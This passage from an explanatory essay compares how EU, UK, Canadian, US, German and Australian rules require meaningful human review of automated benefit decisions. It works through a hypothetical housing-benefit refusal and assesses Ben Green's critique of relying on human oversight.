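The member states agreed their position in October 2026, but talks can't start until the Parliament agrees its own, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until the two sides reach a deal, agencies must follow the existing article.

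### What counts as meaningful involvement

European regulators have tried to stop agencies from avoiding Article 22 by having somebody just press a button. Green quotes guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and a similar warning from the British regulator about rubber-stamping. The UK's 2025 Act wrote this standard into law. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement, and a minister can specify by regulation which cases qualify.

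None of the policies Green examined defines "meaningful" precisely, but he finds three recurring requirements. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the software, must understand how it works, and must consider all the relevant information instead of depending on its output.

The example agency's staffing shows how much room this leaves. If four officials approve 10,000 proposals a month, each proposal gets less than three minutes. Even if the officials have full authority to override the machine, they have no time to look beyond the proposal, so they fail the requirement to consider all the relevant information. With 28 officials and 20 minutes per claim, the agency would have a much better argument that its review is meaningful. But these requirements concern the conditions under which officials work, and an agency could meet all of them while its officials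 still missed most errors. Planting errors in the proposals would test more directly whether officials catch them. If they caught only five of 100, the agency could hardly call their review meaningful, but neither the GDPR nor the British Act sets a minimum detection rate.

An agency can promise human approval without giving the reviewer authority to change the decision. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for disabled people according to individual plans. In December 2025 the agency that runs it announced that trained staff would always approve the plans. Earlier that month, the Guardian had reported on an internal briefing which suggested that computers would generate the plans and staff couldn't amend them, according to Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS*. If both accounts are accurate, the NDIS would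 have a human-in-the-loop structure, because no plan would take effect without approval, but staff would not have meaningful involvement, because they couldn't change the plans.

### How much harm a decision could do

Canada's federal government bases its rules mainly on the stakes of the decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires an agency to assess a system before using it, and to publish the result. The assessment puts the system at one of four levels. The table follows the version of the directive in force in April 2024, which the government has since amended.

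| Level | Likely effects of a decision | Can software decide alone? | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | Yes | No special approval |
| II | Moderate impact, probably reversible and short-term | Yes | No special approval |
| III | High impact, hard to reverse and ongoing | No, a human makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
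| IV | Very high impact, irreversible and perpetual | No, a human makes the final decision | The Treasury Board |

The Directive also covers software that only assists officials, so an agency can't avoid it by adding an official to the process. Every agency it covers must test its system for bias before launch, check that the data are accurate and up to date, and monitor the results. From level II upwards, outside experts must review the system. At the higher levels, anyone denied a benefit must get a meaningful explanation with the decision, whether or not an official approved it. In this respect, Canadian claimants are better off than Europeans who have a right to an explanation only if no official was involved.

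The main difficulty is that one level covers the whole system, although a wrong decision harms some people more than others. Most tenants whom the example agency wrongly refuses can get their money later, which suggests level II. But a tenant who is already behind with the rent may lose her home before the agency corrects its mistake. If the agency sets the level for the typical claimant, it will underestimate the harm to her. The agency also has a reason to choose level II, because level III would require it to hire officials. The Directive binds only federal bodies, so provincial and municipal benefits need their own rules.

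The requirements of the EU's AI Act also depend on the stakes. The Act treats certain AI systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee these systems while they are in use. The overseers need to understand the system's limits, watch for their own automation bias, and be able to reject an output or stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to give them the necessary training and authority.

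Article 14 doesn't generally require an official to approve each decision, so a hybrid system could comply, and possibly even a fully autonomous one under close supervision. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on street cameras, it normally requires two people to confirm a match.

The Act also doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, because its definition of AI excludes such software. Robodebt's central calculation was a division by 26, so a similar scheme in Europe could probably avoid the rules for high-risk systems. Article 22 would still apply, since it isn't limited to AI.

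The high-risk rules aren't in force yet. They were due in August 2026, but the Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports a deal in May to postpone them. The rules for uses such as benefits will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

In the United States, a White House budget office memorandum from April 2025, M-25-21, sets rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them and train their operators. Agencies must also ensure suitable human oversight, and should offer people human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. If a system doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must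 stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

Like Article 14, the memorandum leaves agencies considerable freedom to decide when a person steps in. But it applies only to federal agencies, and states administer many American benefits. It wouldn't have covered MiDAS or the Arkansas home-care algorithm, both state systems.

### Whether the rules leave room for judgment

German law comes closest to regulating automation by whether a decision is suited to software. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect in 2017, an agency can issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An agency has discretion when the law lets it choose what to do, usually with the word "may". It has a margin of assessment when courts only partly review its evaluation,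 as with the grading of an exam.

The Australian payment cancellations show how the test would work. While the law said "must", a computer could have made the cancellations if another provision allowed it. Full automation would have had to stop the day Parliament changed the word to "may". Such a rule would have given the agencies' lawyers a clear reason to review the software. Finland similarly limits automation to matters that don't need case-by-case consideration.

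Some decisions that call for judgment can pass the German test. The word "reasonable" in "reasonable rent" is vague, but German lawyers don't usually regard such a term as leaving an agency a margin of assessment if a court can fully check how the agency applied it. A legislature could therefore allow software to decide which rents are reasonable, including for a tenant who pays more because she uses a wheelchair.

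iTnews reports that the original bill to reform the NDIS, Australia's disability support scheme, allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations", which it defined to include discretionary decisions. Ed Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, said the bill needed much better safeguards against wrong or unlawful decisions, and that automated decisions would be harder to review. Germany, by contrast, doesn't let software make discretionary decisions alone, even if another law says it can, unless that law also sets aside section 35a.

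The bill was also meant to control spending. The government's May budget had forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years, and the bill kept most of the cuts included in that figure, according to SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026). Weisenberger's *Robodebt encore?* (2026) reports that Parliament passed the bill in August 2026. Amendments may have changed the wording on automation, so the original definition isn't a reliable guide to what the final law allows.

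The Attorney-General is still leading work on a framework of general safeguards for automated decisions across federal agencies, three years after the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended better legal and ethical governance of such decisions. In September 2026, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill. According to a machine-written summary on OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions. Because the bill would regulate automation that other laws authorise, its effect on the NDIS would depend on those exceptions.

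### One refusal under three tests

The example agency refused the tenant with a daughter because it counted €300 of back pay as her normal wages. The table shows how the EU, Canadian and German rules would treat that refusal, depending on who or what made it.

| How the agency refused her | EU: Article 22 | Canada: the Directive | Germany: section 35a |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official checked her wages and refused | Outside the ban | Allowed at every level | Doesn't apply |
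| An official clicked "approve" without checking | Probably counts as solely automated, so a law must authorise it | Seems to meet the wording at every level | Doesn't apply |
| The machine refused alone | A law must authorise it and protect her rights | Allowed at levels I and II only | Allowed if another law permits it, since the formula leaves no discretion |

The laws differ most in how they treat an official who approves a system's output without checking it. Article 22, at least as regulators interpret it, treats her decision much like a fully automated one. The Canadian Directive requires a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV but sets no explicit standard for how carefully. In Germany, section 35a doesn't apply because the decision isn't fully automated. But if the law gives the official discretion, she must exercise it, and a court can overturn her decision if she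 doesn't.

Article 22 applies to each decision, so an agency with a hybrid structure needs an authorising law only for the claims the machine decides. At Canadian level III, by contrast, a human must make the final decision across the whole system, so even the easy grants need an official. To avoid this, an agency might try to assess grants and refusals as two separate systems, with the grants at a lower level.

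A real German housing-benefit office would instead follow Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, because housing benefit belongs to social law. The section allows a fully automated decision as long as nothing about the case calls for an official. The agency must also take into account important facts that the claimant has supplied and the automated process would miss. If the tenant had written "my August wages include back pay" on her form, the agency could not lawfully decide her claim from the total alone. It would in effect have to route the claim to an official or build software that could deal with the note. The provision wouldn't help her if she didn't mention the back pay.

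Under all three sets of rules, the agency could follow the correct procedure and still wrongly refuse her. She would win her appeal because the benefit rules exclude one-off payments, not because a machine made the decision.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green looked at how laws and official guidance use human oversight. He collected 41 documents and sorted them by their central requirement.

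| Central requirement | Documents | What they are | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict solely automated decisions | 20 | All passed or proposed laws | GDPR |
| Preserve human discretion | 14 | One law, three pieces of guidance, ten documents on risk-assessment tools | Canada's Directive |
| Require meaningful human input | 7 | Two passed or proposed laws, five pieces of guidance | Washington State's facial-recognition law |

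"Discretion" here means that a person is free to depart from the software, whereas the German test concerns whether the benefit law itself leaves a choice. Green found the documents by searching and chose the ten on risk assessment because the tools were controversial, so the numbers also don't show how common each approach is worldwide.

He argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions encourage agencies to add a token reviewer and miss most of the systems people worry about, since courts and child-protection agencies already have a person make the final decision. Rules that preserve discretion depend on people knowing when to depart from the software, and he thinks most of the evidence shows that they don't. In London, for example, police officers judged facial-recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. Requirements for "meaningful" input are better in principle,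 but he considers their components either hard to achieve or unlikely to improve decisions.

Green's more serious criticism is that oversight makes bad tools acceptable. In two American cases, state supreme courts allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing, partly because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. If judges can't tell which scores are wrong, that freedom gives defendants little protection, even though the courts relied on it to allow the scores. The agency and the supplier can then blame the judge or caseworker when something goes wrong.

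The court rulings show that people use oversight as a justification, but they don't show that courts or agencies would have rejected the tools without it. Green's view of the evidence is also somewhat too pessimistic. He mentions the Allegheny staff who caught many faulty scores, but the more encouraging Colorado trial came out after his article.

He proposes moving the main safeguard to an earlier stage. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify doing so in writing. It would need to show that the algorithm respects fundamental rights, suits the decision and is trustworthy, and provide evidence that any human oversight works. It would then publish the justification, and could start using the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval.

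The example agency then couldn't honestly present a review that only lowers wrong decisions from 400 to 392 as a strong safeguard. It would have to improve the review or ask the public to accept a machine that is wrong on 4% of claims.

Canada already does part of this. Agencies publish an impact assessment before launch, and senior officials approve the riskier systems. But each agency assesses its own systems, the approval comes from inside government, and the Directive doesn't require evidence that human reviewers catch errors.

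Democratic approval is the weaker part of Green's proposal. The Dutch childcare benefits inquiry criticised legislators, among others, so their approval in advance might not have protected the families. Australia's parliament approved the NDIS changes, and Weisenberger reports that dozens of politicians missed the vote. A vote is more useful if legislators know the error rate, which is a good reason to keep Green's two requirements together. The process would also be burdensome if it applied to every small change in a program, so somebody would have to decide which systems and updates are important enough to require it, which would bring back the problem of judging the stakes.

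### What a right to human review can still do

Some people defend human review without claiming that it makes decisions more accurate. Green cites Reuben Binns, a computer scientist who argues that treating people as individuals requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context. On this view, a tenant whose employer went bankrupt deserves to have somebody consider her situation, even if officials as a group make slightly more mistakes than the machine. The argument is strongest where the law gives officials something to weigh, and much weaker when the only question is whether €2,150 is more than €2,000. Green also cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who argues that a general right to a human decision may be unwise.

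The courts have also closed part of the loophole Green describes. He wrote in 2022 that, by the letter of the law, any nominal human involvement was enough to avoid restrictions on solely automated decisions. After the *SCHUFA* ruling, a score can fall under Article 22 even if somebody else makes the final decision. EDRi defends the existing article on another ground, that a prohibition protects people without requiring them to do anything. The state needs a legal basis before it automates, and someone can challenge the whole system if that basis is missing.

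Review on request also differs from having an official approve every proposal, because the person who requests it can provide new information, such as the tenant's payslip. Green treats both mainly as chances to override an algorithm, and most of his evidence comes from people who had to judge its output without help from the person affected. In the earlier calculation, appeals corrected more errors than having an official approve every claim, even though few tenants appealed.

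But Green correctly argues that this kind of right puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. A legislature could reduce that burden by requiring agencies to send a draft decision before any refusal takes effect, showing the figures they used and allowing ten days to correct them. The tenant would then see "August wages: €2,150" and could reply that €300 of it was back pay, without having to write an appeal or know whether a machine had made the decision.
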